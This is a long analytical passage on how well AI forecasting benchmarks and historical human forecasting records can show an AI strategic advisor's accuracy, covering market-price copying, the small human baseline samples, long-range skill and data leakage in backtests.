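The human score on ForecastBench comes from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024. AI systems have improved since then and now answer different questions, so comparing them with the superforecasters depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI systems that keep improving with a single round of human forecasts. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, although research on forecasting tournaments found that teams consistently outperform individuals. About eight people forecast each question, whereas a basic order from Good Judgment uses sixteen or more. The score therefore probably understates what superforecasters can do in good conditions.

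The institute had already named the 2024 baseline as a weakness and said that the extrapolation grows less reliable over time. It also tested the adjustment in simulations, where rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, against 0.64 for plain Brier scores. In FutureEval, professionals and bots answer the same questions at the same time, and the best bots there also now nearly match the professionals, which an old baseline cannot explain. A new round of superforecaster forecasts may also measure something different from the old one, since top human forecasters now use AI to find information and check their analysis.

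One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. This objection applies less to Cassi, whose system also combines several models.

The small sample behind the human score is a more serious problem. The superforecasters answered 90 market questions, but only 57 had resolved by August 2026. Those 57 count for half of their overall score, and their 521 resolved dataset questions count for the other half. On the market questions, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. The 95% interval for their lead over the market runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, or from almost nothing to more than a third of the market's error.

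Readers also can't compare the published index over time. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. The index fell because harder questions entered the pool, raising average difficulty by 37%, and the formula produces a lower index when average difficulty rises. An official who saw only the two index figures would conclude that superforecasters had become worse. Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score instead.

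Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test much judgment. Its examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, both of which resolve from standard databases. According to Dominus, half of the market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so the crowd already considers them nearly settled.

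### Forecasts that resemble the market price

ForecastBench gives every entrant the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. The benchmark's managers reported that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, mostly repeated that price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. In July 2026, Good Judgment complained that nobody had examined whether the top systems were forecasting or only repeating market prices.

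In August, Dominus compared AI forecasting entries with the market, using 423,396 resolved market forecasts. The analysis covered the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. For each entry, Dominus drew random samples from its questions 2,000 times and used the variation in its average adjusted score to calculate a 95% interval. An interval entirely above zero means the entry did worse than the market.

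Of the 527 entries, 437 were clearly worse than the market. If the other 90 were exactly as good as the market, about two would seem to beat it by luck, and exactly two did. Dominus then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false findings to at most 5%. After that correction, 442 entries did worse than the market and none did better.

The two entries that came close were Cassi's system, with an adjusted score of −0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters, with −0.0173 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is right for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the start as the human baseline. The argument is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it topped the ranking on market questions. That ranking was based partly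 on the same outcomes, so the optimizer's curse applies to Cassi's score.

The adjusted score also compares the 442 entries with the price on the due date, although Dominus describes them as worse than the price they "were handed". The due-date price is ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the older price, so the comparison is a little harsher than it sounds. A forecaster who submitted the older price unchanged would have an index of 70.9, and 204 of the 273 entries on the main leaderboard, about three-quarters, scored no better than that.

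The institute runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price in the prompt. Their typical index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, and 68.1 with it, still below the score for copying the price. These models lack the search tools and other software that the best entrants use, so the best entrants' scores would probably fall less without the price.

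Close agreement with the market price does not prove that a forecaster copied it. In one anonymous entry among the top 30, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price, but outside teams do not publish their prompts, and a well-informed forecaster would often agree with a good market anyway. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one wrote that a market price of 36% was "about right".

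A Financial Times test compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI matched the market, and in explaining one forecast it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, they put the chance of that cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. This account comes from Good Judgment, whose forecasters the test favours, and interest-rate decisions are a small and unusual set of questions.

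A ministry should want its advisor to use good market prices, but many strategic questions have none. There may be no market on whether a rival's leader has privately decided on a blockade, for example, or the market may have few informed traders. An index score earned with prices in the prompt is poor evidence of how the same system would do on such a question. FutureEval is better evidence because its bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts, although they can still look up prices on other platforms.

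### How much of this is about strategy?

Metaculus lists geopolitics as one of 17 categories in its tournament. The typical questions it cites are how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by a given date. A fuller breakdown is available for Bench to the Future 2, a test by the AI forecasting company FutureSearch with 1,417 questions from October 2025 that resolved by the end of that year. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 11% of the questions concern international security and diplomacy, with small additional groups on Gaza diplomacy and Iran's nuclear programme. Regulation and policy make up about 23%, US government 13%, the economy and markets 12%, and court cases and investigations 10%.

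Eleven percent of 1,417 is about 156 questions. On the full set, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.143, a gap of 0.012 with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.021. With only 156 questions, the interval would be about three times as wide, or roughly 0.03 either way, and the same gap would be hard to tell from luck. Even a large general test can therefore leave a ministry unsure which system is better on the subject the ministry handles.

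Good average scores can also come from habits that suit ordinary questions. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their prompt, that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo" because the world usually changes slowly. This advice works for most questions, and it would have led to correct forecasts about the Suez exercises every year until 1973. But forecasters with excellent records can fail badly where change is fast. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. An AI did solve one. A single miss at 5% is unremarkable, but Alexander lists many similar underestimates of AI progress.

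The ministry's decision about the ships also depends on conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another occurs. About a year before Alexander's survey, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary forecasts. Experts there told Alexander that AI was improving but probably still behind top superforecasters. They are preparing a new test, and for causal questions they use a strategy game that can be replayed from the same position.

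### Leaders' incentives and follow-through

Liptay and colleagues also studied how forecasts fail. They ran a backtest, in which a system forecasts past events from earlier information, using AI agents that searched and read a stored copy of the web from October 2025. Expert human forecasters then read Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on 130 questions where it had done worst, either in absolute terms or compared with a stronger forecaster that the team had built. The experts considered even most of these forecasts high quality, but found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24. The review kept only errors that the agent repeated on a second run.

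Some of these errors were technical. For example, the agent would show that an extreme outcome was unlikely and then lower the probability of a milder one too. The errors about the world were mostly about leaders. The agent misjudged whether they would do what they had said they would, or missed what they stood to gain.

One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a new nationwide strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. Their union was already holding a two-week warning strike, which did not count. The agent gave a probability of 72% because the union president had said the next phase would be "total". At the same press conference, the president had said the union would meet afterwards to decide on a full strike. The agent noted this during its research but left it out of its final reasoning. The stronger forecaster gave 30%, because talks had produced progress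 on five of seven demands, the union usually allowed the government some weeks after a warning strike, and universities closed for Christmas. The union suspended the strike and signed an agreement in December.

The other case was a Brazilian bill on recycling and reuse, which the lower house had repeatedly scheduled but never voted on. The agent gave it a 30% chance. Its 17 searches covered bill numbers and procedure, and none mentioned COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host. The summit gave the government a strong reason to pass the bill quickly, and the stronger forecaster took this into account and gave 70%. The house approved the bill twelve days before the summit opened.

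The agent's probability was too high in the Nigerian case, because it took a threat literally, and too low in the Brazilian case, because it expected a pattern of delay to continue. Lowering all its probabilities would have improved the first forecast and worsened the second. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in a calibration check. A strategic advisor must make similar judgments about whether a rival's ultimatum is a bargaining move and whether a rival that has always backed down now has a reason not to.

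These 24 cases do not show how often the agent makes strategic errors. The reviewers saw only bad forecasts, so they would have missed cases where the agent was right for poor reasons, and nobody compared it with human experts on the same questions. The questions lean towards politics and policy, which may also have made errors about leaders more common. The stronger forecaster's success in the two examples doesn't prove much either, since the researchers chose many of the 130 questions because it had done better on them. They also acknowledge that it may be overfitted to this set of questions. Its average Brier score was 0.119, against 0.130 for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same questions. The clearest difference in its explanations was that it considered how it might be wrong, which was among the three most prominent features in 38% of them, compared with 10% for Claude.

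### A war that began after training

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) is the closest public test to a strategic crisis. It covers the war that began in late February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The models had finished training before the war started. Li and colleagues chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions about what might happen next, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. For each moment, they gave the models articles that 12 news outlets had published up to then and asked for an analysis and a probability.

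The models did best on economics and logistics. They explained that Iran could effectively close the strait without sinking many ships, because insurers would cancel cover. When Qatar stopped producing liquefied gas, they predicted that Europe and Asia would bid against each other and that poorer Asian buyers would run short first. They generally discounted Iranian threats of unlimited war and predicted that retaliation would focus on military targets.

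The models had more difficulty forecasting politics with many actors. On 27 February, the day before the strikes, most of them assessed that the American build-up had gone beyond ordinary pressure. But when the researchers asked whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash gave weight to reports of progress in talks and interpreted the build-up as leverage. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that the deployment had created its own momentum and that diplomacy could no longer be the main strategy. The mistake here was to treat preparations for war as a bargaining move, whereas in the Nigerian case it was to treat a threat as a commitment.

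Gemini also rated British participation as moderately to highly likely, citing opposition politicians' calls for it. The other two gave more weight to Britain's decision to stay out of the first strikes and its lack of warships in the Gulf. Over the eleven moments, the models' forecasts shifted from rapid containment to a long war of attrition. None predicted a direct war between major nuclear powers.

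Li and colleagues base these findings on reading the answers, and treat the probabilities as secondary. A well-argued answer may still be a poor forecast, and the readers knew how the first weeks of the war had gone. The researchers gave each question at least a week to resolve and counted any event that had not happened by the time of writing as not having occurred, although the war was still going on. One answer listed under 28 February discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader, which the study's own timeline dates to 3 March. This suggests that either the information limits failed or the study misfiled the answer. All 42 questions also concern one war. If the average correlation between them were only 0.1, they would carry as much information as about eight independent questions, far too few to rank the models.

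## Does skill on short-range questions carry over to forecasts of ten years or more?

The questions about the Iran war resolved within weeks, and most tournament questions resolve within months. The blockade question runs for five years, and a ministry planning a fleet or an alliance has to look even further ahead. The ministry would like to treat a good short-range score as evidence about its advisor's long-range forecasts. No language model has existed long enough for its ten-year forecasts to resolve, so the evidence comes mostly from human forecasters, and there is less of it at longer horizons.

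### Skill that lasts from year to year

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete in forecasting world events. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, whose team won every year, describe the contest in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019). Their team, the Good Judgment Project, collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events, such as the 2012 Russian presidential election. Its method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%.

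The questions in IARPA's forecasting tournament generally ran for between a month and a year, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). IARPA also chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, which would exclude a question about a war with a 2% chance of happening.

Within those limits, skill lasted. Each year the project named its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters, and about 70% of them kept that rank the following year. If luck had put them there, nearly all would have lost it. The project moved them into elite teams, which may have helped them keep their rank, but among all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next.

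Skill also carried over to somewhat longer horizons. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead. Luke Muehlhauser, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, summarises an unpublished project report on how well forecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't. At 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did about no better than chance, while superforecasters did much better than chance and roughly as well as they did at 125 days. Few questions stayed open for more than a year, so the 375-day result probably rests on a small and unusual set.

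### A government unit that kept score

The best record of forecasting inside a government comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts made between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports, but the finished reports omitted the numbers. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Two outside experts later judged the outcomes.

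The forecasts Mandel and Barnes studied had an average Brier score of 0.074, where lower is better, whereas always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.240. About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Mandel and Barnes found no significant difference in discrimination between forecasts of up to six months and forecasts of six months to about a year. That is encouraging, but the record doesn't cover longer forecasts.

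The 1,514 were also the forecasts that Mandel and Barnes could score. About 16% of the unit's unconditional forecasts had no number because the analyst had used words like "could" or "might". Of those with numbers, a fifth had unclear outcomes. When Mandel and Barnes added each group back with middling values, the Brier score rose only to 0.090 or 0.097. They did not score conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of all the unit's judgments and are the kind a ministry depends on when deciding whether to send ships.

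*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, which extends the research to 3,622 forecasts, found no support for the idea that good records are explained by easy questions.

The Canadian analysts were underconfident. Their probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 13 percentage points on average, and Mandel and Barnes cut this gap to under 5 points by moving every forecast towards the nearer end of the scale. In the version that fits the unit's own scale, 10% becomes zero and 90% becomes certainty. This reduces the average gap, but it would erase the 1 in 10 warning of war. A correction that a ministry fits to ordinary questions can erase an AI advisor's warnings in the same way.

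### Why agencies seldom keep scores

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy and therefore do not know how accurate they are. Canada is an exception. Mandel and Barnes say most organisations do not track accuracy because analysts seldom put numbers on their forecasts, agencies do not routinely record outcomes, and some officials may fear what a scorecard would reveal.

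Vague forecasts can mislead leaders and cannot be scored for accuracy. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought a planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success. Mellers and colleagues recount that the chiefs told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean something more likely.

Many analysts also object in principle to measuring forecast accuracy. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) collected their arguments in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*. Some analysts said that nobody can measure accuracy, because the truth often stays unknown and a warning may prevent the event. Others opposed measuring it because a good analysis can end in a wrong forecast and policymakers need understanding more than predictions. They preferred to review the reasoning case by case.

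Lehner and colleagues accept such reviews for single cases but do not trust them as a measure of accuracy, because experts misremember their own forecasts. In earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later co-led the Good Judgment Project, political analysts remembered their probabilities as 10 to 15 points closer to what actually happened than they had been. The bias generally grows with time, so it should be worst for forecasts that take ten years to resolve.

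To show that scoring was possible, Lehner and colleagues took ten published products and asked five reviewers to infer a probability from the wording of each forecast. Other experts, who had not seen the forecasts, judged whether the events had happened. Of the 34 events that the reviewers put at about 80%, 28 occurred, but only 7 of the 15 they put at about 60% did. Overall, the forecasts were reasonably calibrated and slightly overconfident. This surprised the researchers, who had expected analysts to have a strong illusion of accuracy. Eight of the ten products came from the commercial publishers Jane's and Stratfor, so the trial shows more about the method than about intelligence agencies.

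### Between one year and ten

In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser tried to study longer horizons using old forecasts, whose outcomes are already known, but found that they can rarely be scored. Some are too vague. A 1964 forecast said that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, and whether it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the US population aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources found for checking it disagreed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

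Even clear, checkable forecasts usually came without probabilities, so we can't tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was well calibrated or badly overconfident. Most of the old exercises also lacked a simple baseline for comparison. Forecasters had little reason to be careful, because nobody planned to check their accuracy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who ran or funded even the best-known exercises never scored the forecasts.

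Public forecasting platforms avoid most of these problems, but few of their questions have run for long. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav analysed about 45,000 forecasts each from Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site for amateur forecasters. The forecasts were made between one day and ten years before the outcome. Accuracy was almost unrelated to the time remaining (correlations of 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). Questions that ran longer received very slightly more accurate forecasts. Within a single question, forecasts generally became more accurate as the outcome approached.

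These results fit together if long questions are easier than short ones. Suppose the true chance that a ceasefire will last until March is 50%, and the true chance that a neighbour will leave the United Nations within ten years is 2%. A forecaster who knows both probabilities expects a Brier score of 0.25 on the first question and 0.02 on the second. The forecaster's average score would improve with the horizon, even without special insight into the distant future.

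niplav also estimated how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance. One type of curve, fitted to all the PredictionBook forecasts, gave 18 years. Another gave 75 days. For Metaculus the two answers were 3.6 years and one day. A ministry that extends its advisor's short-range scores along a curve would be choosing its answer when it chose the curve.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

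A fairer test is to ask the same question over several time horizons. Tetlock did this in 1988 and 1997, as a side project to a larger study of expert judgment, and waited until 2022 for the last outcomes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the probability of 40 possible border changes and secessions over the same periods. The researchers counted people as specialists if they had worked or published on the topic. Over 25 years, there were 5 changes in 42 nuclear cases and 9 in 40 border cases.

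The simplest rival method always predicts no change. It gives every change a probability of zero, so the squared error is 1 for each case that changed and 0 for the rest. Its Brier score is therefore the share of cases that changed, which is 5/42 (0.12) for nuclear weapons and 9/40 (0.23) for borders. A second method gives every case the base rate for its period. This is a harder test because nobody could have known that rate in advance.

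| Topic and horizon | Changes | No change | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 1 of 42 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 4 of 42 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 5 of 42 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 4 of 40 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 5 of 40 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
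| Borders, 25 years | 9 of 40 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all horizons, nuclear specialists had an average error of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-specialists. Most of the specialists' advantage came from better distinguishing cases that changed from those that didn't. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that changed and 9% to the others, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. On border questions, specialists did no better than non-specialists (0.097 against 0.092), and error grew about 2.5 times faster with time than on nuclear questions.

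Some of that growth in error is unavoidable, because more changes accumulate over a longer period. Comparing the forecasters with the base rate allows for this. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the base rate's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. Nuclear specialists' error was still half the base rate's at 25 years.

Tetlock and colleagues read the results as a sign that forecasters who do better early on lose accuracy more slowly. That would help the ministry, but the nuclear evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The five changes involve only three countries, because both groups forecast Pakistan and North Korea, and four of the five had happened by the tenth year. The horizons also overlap, so anyone who gave Pakistan a 60% chance of testing within five years had to give at least 60% for 25 years, and earned credit for the same judgment three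 times. On borders, where four of the nine changes came after the tenth year, most of the forecasters' advantage over the base rate disappeared.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a "sporting chance", and the years after 1997 were fairly calm. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and had to round anything below 5% down to zero, so 65% of all judgments were zero. The study therefore cannot show whether anyone could tell a 2% risk from a 5% one.

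A ranking of forecasters can depend on whether a single event happens. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the order, with average scores of 0.85 for the specialists and 0.73 for the others (lower is better).

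### What a short-range score says about an AI advisor

Some forecasting habits that work over months fail over decades. An advisor trained or selected on short-range questions may learn to favour the status quo, as Metaculus tells its bots to do. On the border questions, always predicting no change would have scored 0.10 at five years but 0.23 at 25 years, hardly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

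Even a small risk grows over a longer period. If the chance of a blockade is 15% in each five-year period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.85², or 28%, over ten years, and 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%, over 25. Most people in the long-range study who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their forecasts by less than this formula requires. The nuclear specialists came closest to it. A ministry can ask its AI advisor today for forecasts over five, ten and 25 years. Forecasts that barely rise need an explanation, such as a reason to expect the danger to fade. Forecasts that fit the formula can still all be wrong.

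The subject of the forecast also matters. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear forecasts were easier because the requirements for building a bomb are much better understood than the causes of border changes. A blockade is probably more like a border change, because it depends on a political decision that a capable state can make fairly quickly. A good record on economic data or weapons programmes would then be weak evidence of skill on the ministry's question, even at the same horizon.

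The forecasters who showed lasting skill in the IARPA tournaments were people who returned each year, but the ministry will keep replacing its model. The ministry can measure how well one model's accuracy predicts its successor's by running both on the same short-range questions for a few months, though the result may not hold for ten-year forecasts.

AI removes some obstacles that kept agencies from scoring their analysts. A model will give a number on request, and software can store it with the date, the model's version and the exact wording of the question. The ministry could now log forecasts on hundreds of questions, each looking one, five, ten and 25 years ahead, next to the "no change" and base-rate forecasts. People would still have to write clear questions and judge the outcomes.

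That archive would fill slowly. If borders change as often as they did after 1997, forty questions like Tetlock's would produce about four changes by December 2031. At that 10% rate, it would take about 280 independent questions to tell an advisor who correctly gives 10% from one who gives 20%. In the meantime, the ministry would have to rely on quicker methods, such as scoring advisors on how well they predict other forecasters' answers or testing them in simulated worlds where decades pass quickly.

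## Can an advisor be scored before its forecasts resolve?

A ministry that cannot wait until 2031 needs a proxy for long-run accuracy that it can measure now. The most direct is a backtest. The ministry could limit the advisor to information from before 2015, ask it about every maritime dispute of that year, and compare its forecasts with what happened. It would have hundreds of scores in an afternoon.

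Backtest scores are informative only if the advisor has no access to the answers. Leakage occurs when information about the outcomes reaches the advisor through its training, its search tools or the choice of questions.

### Leakage through training

Language models learn from text written up to some date, the training cutoff. A model with a 2025 cutoff has learned from thousands of accounts of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so its "forecast" of that war may be recalled from them. Testers usually guard against this by trusting the developer's stated cutoff, by asking the model which events it has information about, or by telling it to answer as though the date were earlier.

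*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested all three safeguards on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. One version of each question offered a choice of values. Another listed each value twice, once marked as known and once as a guess. To measure knowledge, the paper counted only facts that a model could not get right by repeating last month's figure, which puts the chance score at about 27%. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the right value 76% of the time but claimed to know only 38% of the facts. When it said it was guessing, it was still right 61% of the time. Telling it to answer as of a past date cut its claims of knowledge from 39% to 1% but barely changed its accuracy.

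A model's stated training cutoff can be later or earlier than its real one. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023 but did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021. Paleka and colleagues found a possible error in the other direction in a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when the American and Chinese presidents had met in 2023, it answered by default that it did not know, but it gave the correct date, 15 November, when the prompt said its cutoff was November. It may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. The only firm limit on what a model could have learned in training is its release date.

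Reading a model's reasoning also cannot reliably show whether it used later knowledge. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that models told to ignore later knowledge kept an advantage on events from before their cutoff, even when their written reasoning showed no sign of that knowledge. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a stricter check, which splits a forecast's stated reasons into single claims, finds the date of each one, and makes the model try again if any claim relies on information from after the forecast date. This catches leaks in the stated reasons but can miss a remembered outcome that affects only the final number.

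### Leakage through search

An advisor needs current information, so testers usually let it search the web but limit the results to pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked how well this works on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus. They set Google's date filter to the day each question opened, collected about 39,000 pages, and had a language model grade each page for information from after that day. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave a strong hint about the outcome. For 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo did worse, with 81% and 55%.

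Some pages had changed since they first appeared. One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a 2017 missile database whose owners had kept updating it through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article that was itself unaltered but appeared beside a list of related stories, one of which mentioned a launch in December 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by what it leaves out. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which answers the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

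These leaks can make a poor forecaster look excellent. El Lahib and colleagues gave an open model, gpt-oss-120b, 93 questions for which the search had returned the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no documents and 0.242 with clean ones, close to the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Its score with the leakiest pages was 0.108.

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a second filter, in which another model reads every search result, without seeing the question, and removes anything from after the forecast date. Their audit found leakage in only 1.37% of the remaining results. But each forecast could draw on four searches with five results each. If leaks are independent, a forecaster that used all twenty results would still see at least one leak about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.9863²⁰ ≈ 0.24).

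Filtering pages cannot remove the influence of later events on a search engine's ranking. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. Few people outside the field had heard of the institute then, but today's ranking reflects what happened later.

### Leakage through the choice of question

A model can sometimes work out the answer from the fact that someone is asking, even if neither its training data nor its search results reveal the outcome. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller can already grade the forecast, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040.

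If the ministry's backtest in December 2026 includes a resolved question about whether a rival would blockade a certain port before 2030, the blockade must have happened, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2030. An advisor could therefore answer correctly without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set could be answered this way, and at least 10% in another. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the backtest.

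Writing questions after the event adds a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One set built from news articles asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a specific block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Simple programs that looked for such clues got more than 80% of that set's yes-or-no questions right. A ministry that builds its backtest from famous crises will have the same problem, since an advisor that always predicts war would do well on 1914, 1973 and 2022. The ministry should instead choose cases by a rule set in advance, such as "every maritime dispute open on 1 January 2015", and include all the disputes that never escalated.

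### Freezing the web

Bench to the Future 2, the test in which AI agents misjudged leaders' incentives, avoids most search leaks by storing web pages in advance. The team saved about 10,000 pages for each of its 1,417 questions from October 2025, or about 16 million documents in all, 8.7 million of them unique. According to FutureSearch, an agent's query goes to a live search engine, and the system then discards every result that is not in the store. The agent sees only saved pages, but the live engine still ranks them, so the Wuhan problem remains in a weaker form.

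Because every agent sees the same store, small differences in skill are easier to see. Liptay and colleagues say the test detects gaps of 0.004 in Brier score. The smallest statistically significant gap in their results is 0.007 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.011), so 0.004 is about the limit of what the test could detect. FutureSearch reports that 27.3% of the questions resolved yes. Always forecasting that rate would score about 0.198, while the best system scored 0.119.

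A frozen store also lets testers separate skill at research from skill at judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro when the agents did their own research. When Liptay and colleagues gave both models the same research notes and no search tool, Gemini did better, scoring 0.141 to Claude's 0.153 (lower is better). The second comparison is more relevant to a ministry whose analysts already gather the evidence.

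The test wears out as developers train new models on later text. Claude Opus 4.7, with a cutoff of January 2026, already seemed to use knowledge from after October 2025. FutureSearch has since released a third edition with 2,386 questions asked in April and May 2026. Its best single model, Claude Opus 5, has a cutoff of May 2026, so the company looked for signs of leakage:

- In a quiz about May 2026, on events such as the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, the model got none of five answers right.
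- Its lead over other models was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff.
- It made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of the other models.
- In its biggest wins, every important source it cited dated from before the question.

These checks would probably expose a model that had memorised many outcomes, but not one that had memorised only a few. FutureSearch also concedes that a model with more recent training may search better because it knows more recent news. The company ranks its own system first on its own test, but it has published the questions, so others can check the ranking.

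### Replaying the news day by day

A strategic advisor has to revise its forecasts as news arrives, but most backtests collect each forecast only once. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays the period from late December 2025 to the end of March 2026 one day at a time. The agents begin with about 7.1 million stored news articles, and 244,000 more arrive during the simulation. They can search the articles published so far, change any forecast, and move on to the next day. They see the answer to a question once its date passes. The 330 questions come from Al Jazeera's reporting, and the software blocks access to the live web.

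The questions are open-ended, so agents must think of the possible answers as well as their probabilities. The score for a question is

1 − Σ (probability − outcome)²

where the sum covers every answer the agent listed, plus the true answer if it was not on the list. A certain and correct forecast earns 1, no forecast earns 0, and a certain but wrong one earns −1. In a sample forecast from Goel and colleagues, GPT-5.5 gave Balendra Shah a 34% chance of becoming Nepal's prime minister and four others between 5% and 18%. That would earn 0.51 if Shah got the post and −0.17 if it went to someone not on the list.

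GPT-5.5 did best, with its top answer correct for 25% of questions. Several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored below zero overall, worse than if they had made no forecasts.

The replay exposes a weakness that one-off tests miss. GPT-5.5 reached 24.8% accuracy when it updated its forecasts daily, but 31.2% when Goel and colleagues asked it each question afresh, one day before the answer came out. Some of that gain may come from attending to one question at a time, but a second experiment also suggests that old forecasts hold agents back. In that experiment, all the agents started from the weakest agent's forecasts. Most improved, but none brought its score back up to zero, although they could see that they were losing points. A ministry that asks its advisor to watch the island for five years should therefore also have a fresh copy of the model answer the question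 periodically, without seeing the earlier forecasts.

In FutureSim nothing an agent forecasts can affect events, so the test cannot show whether its advice would have helped.

### Why five-year backtests are out of reach

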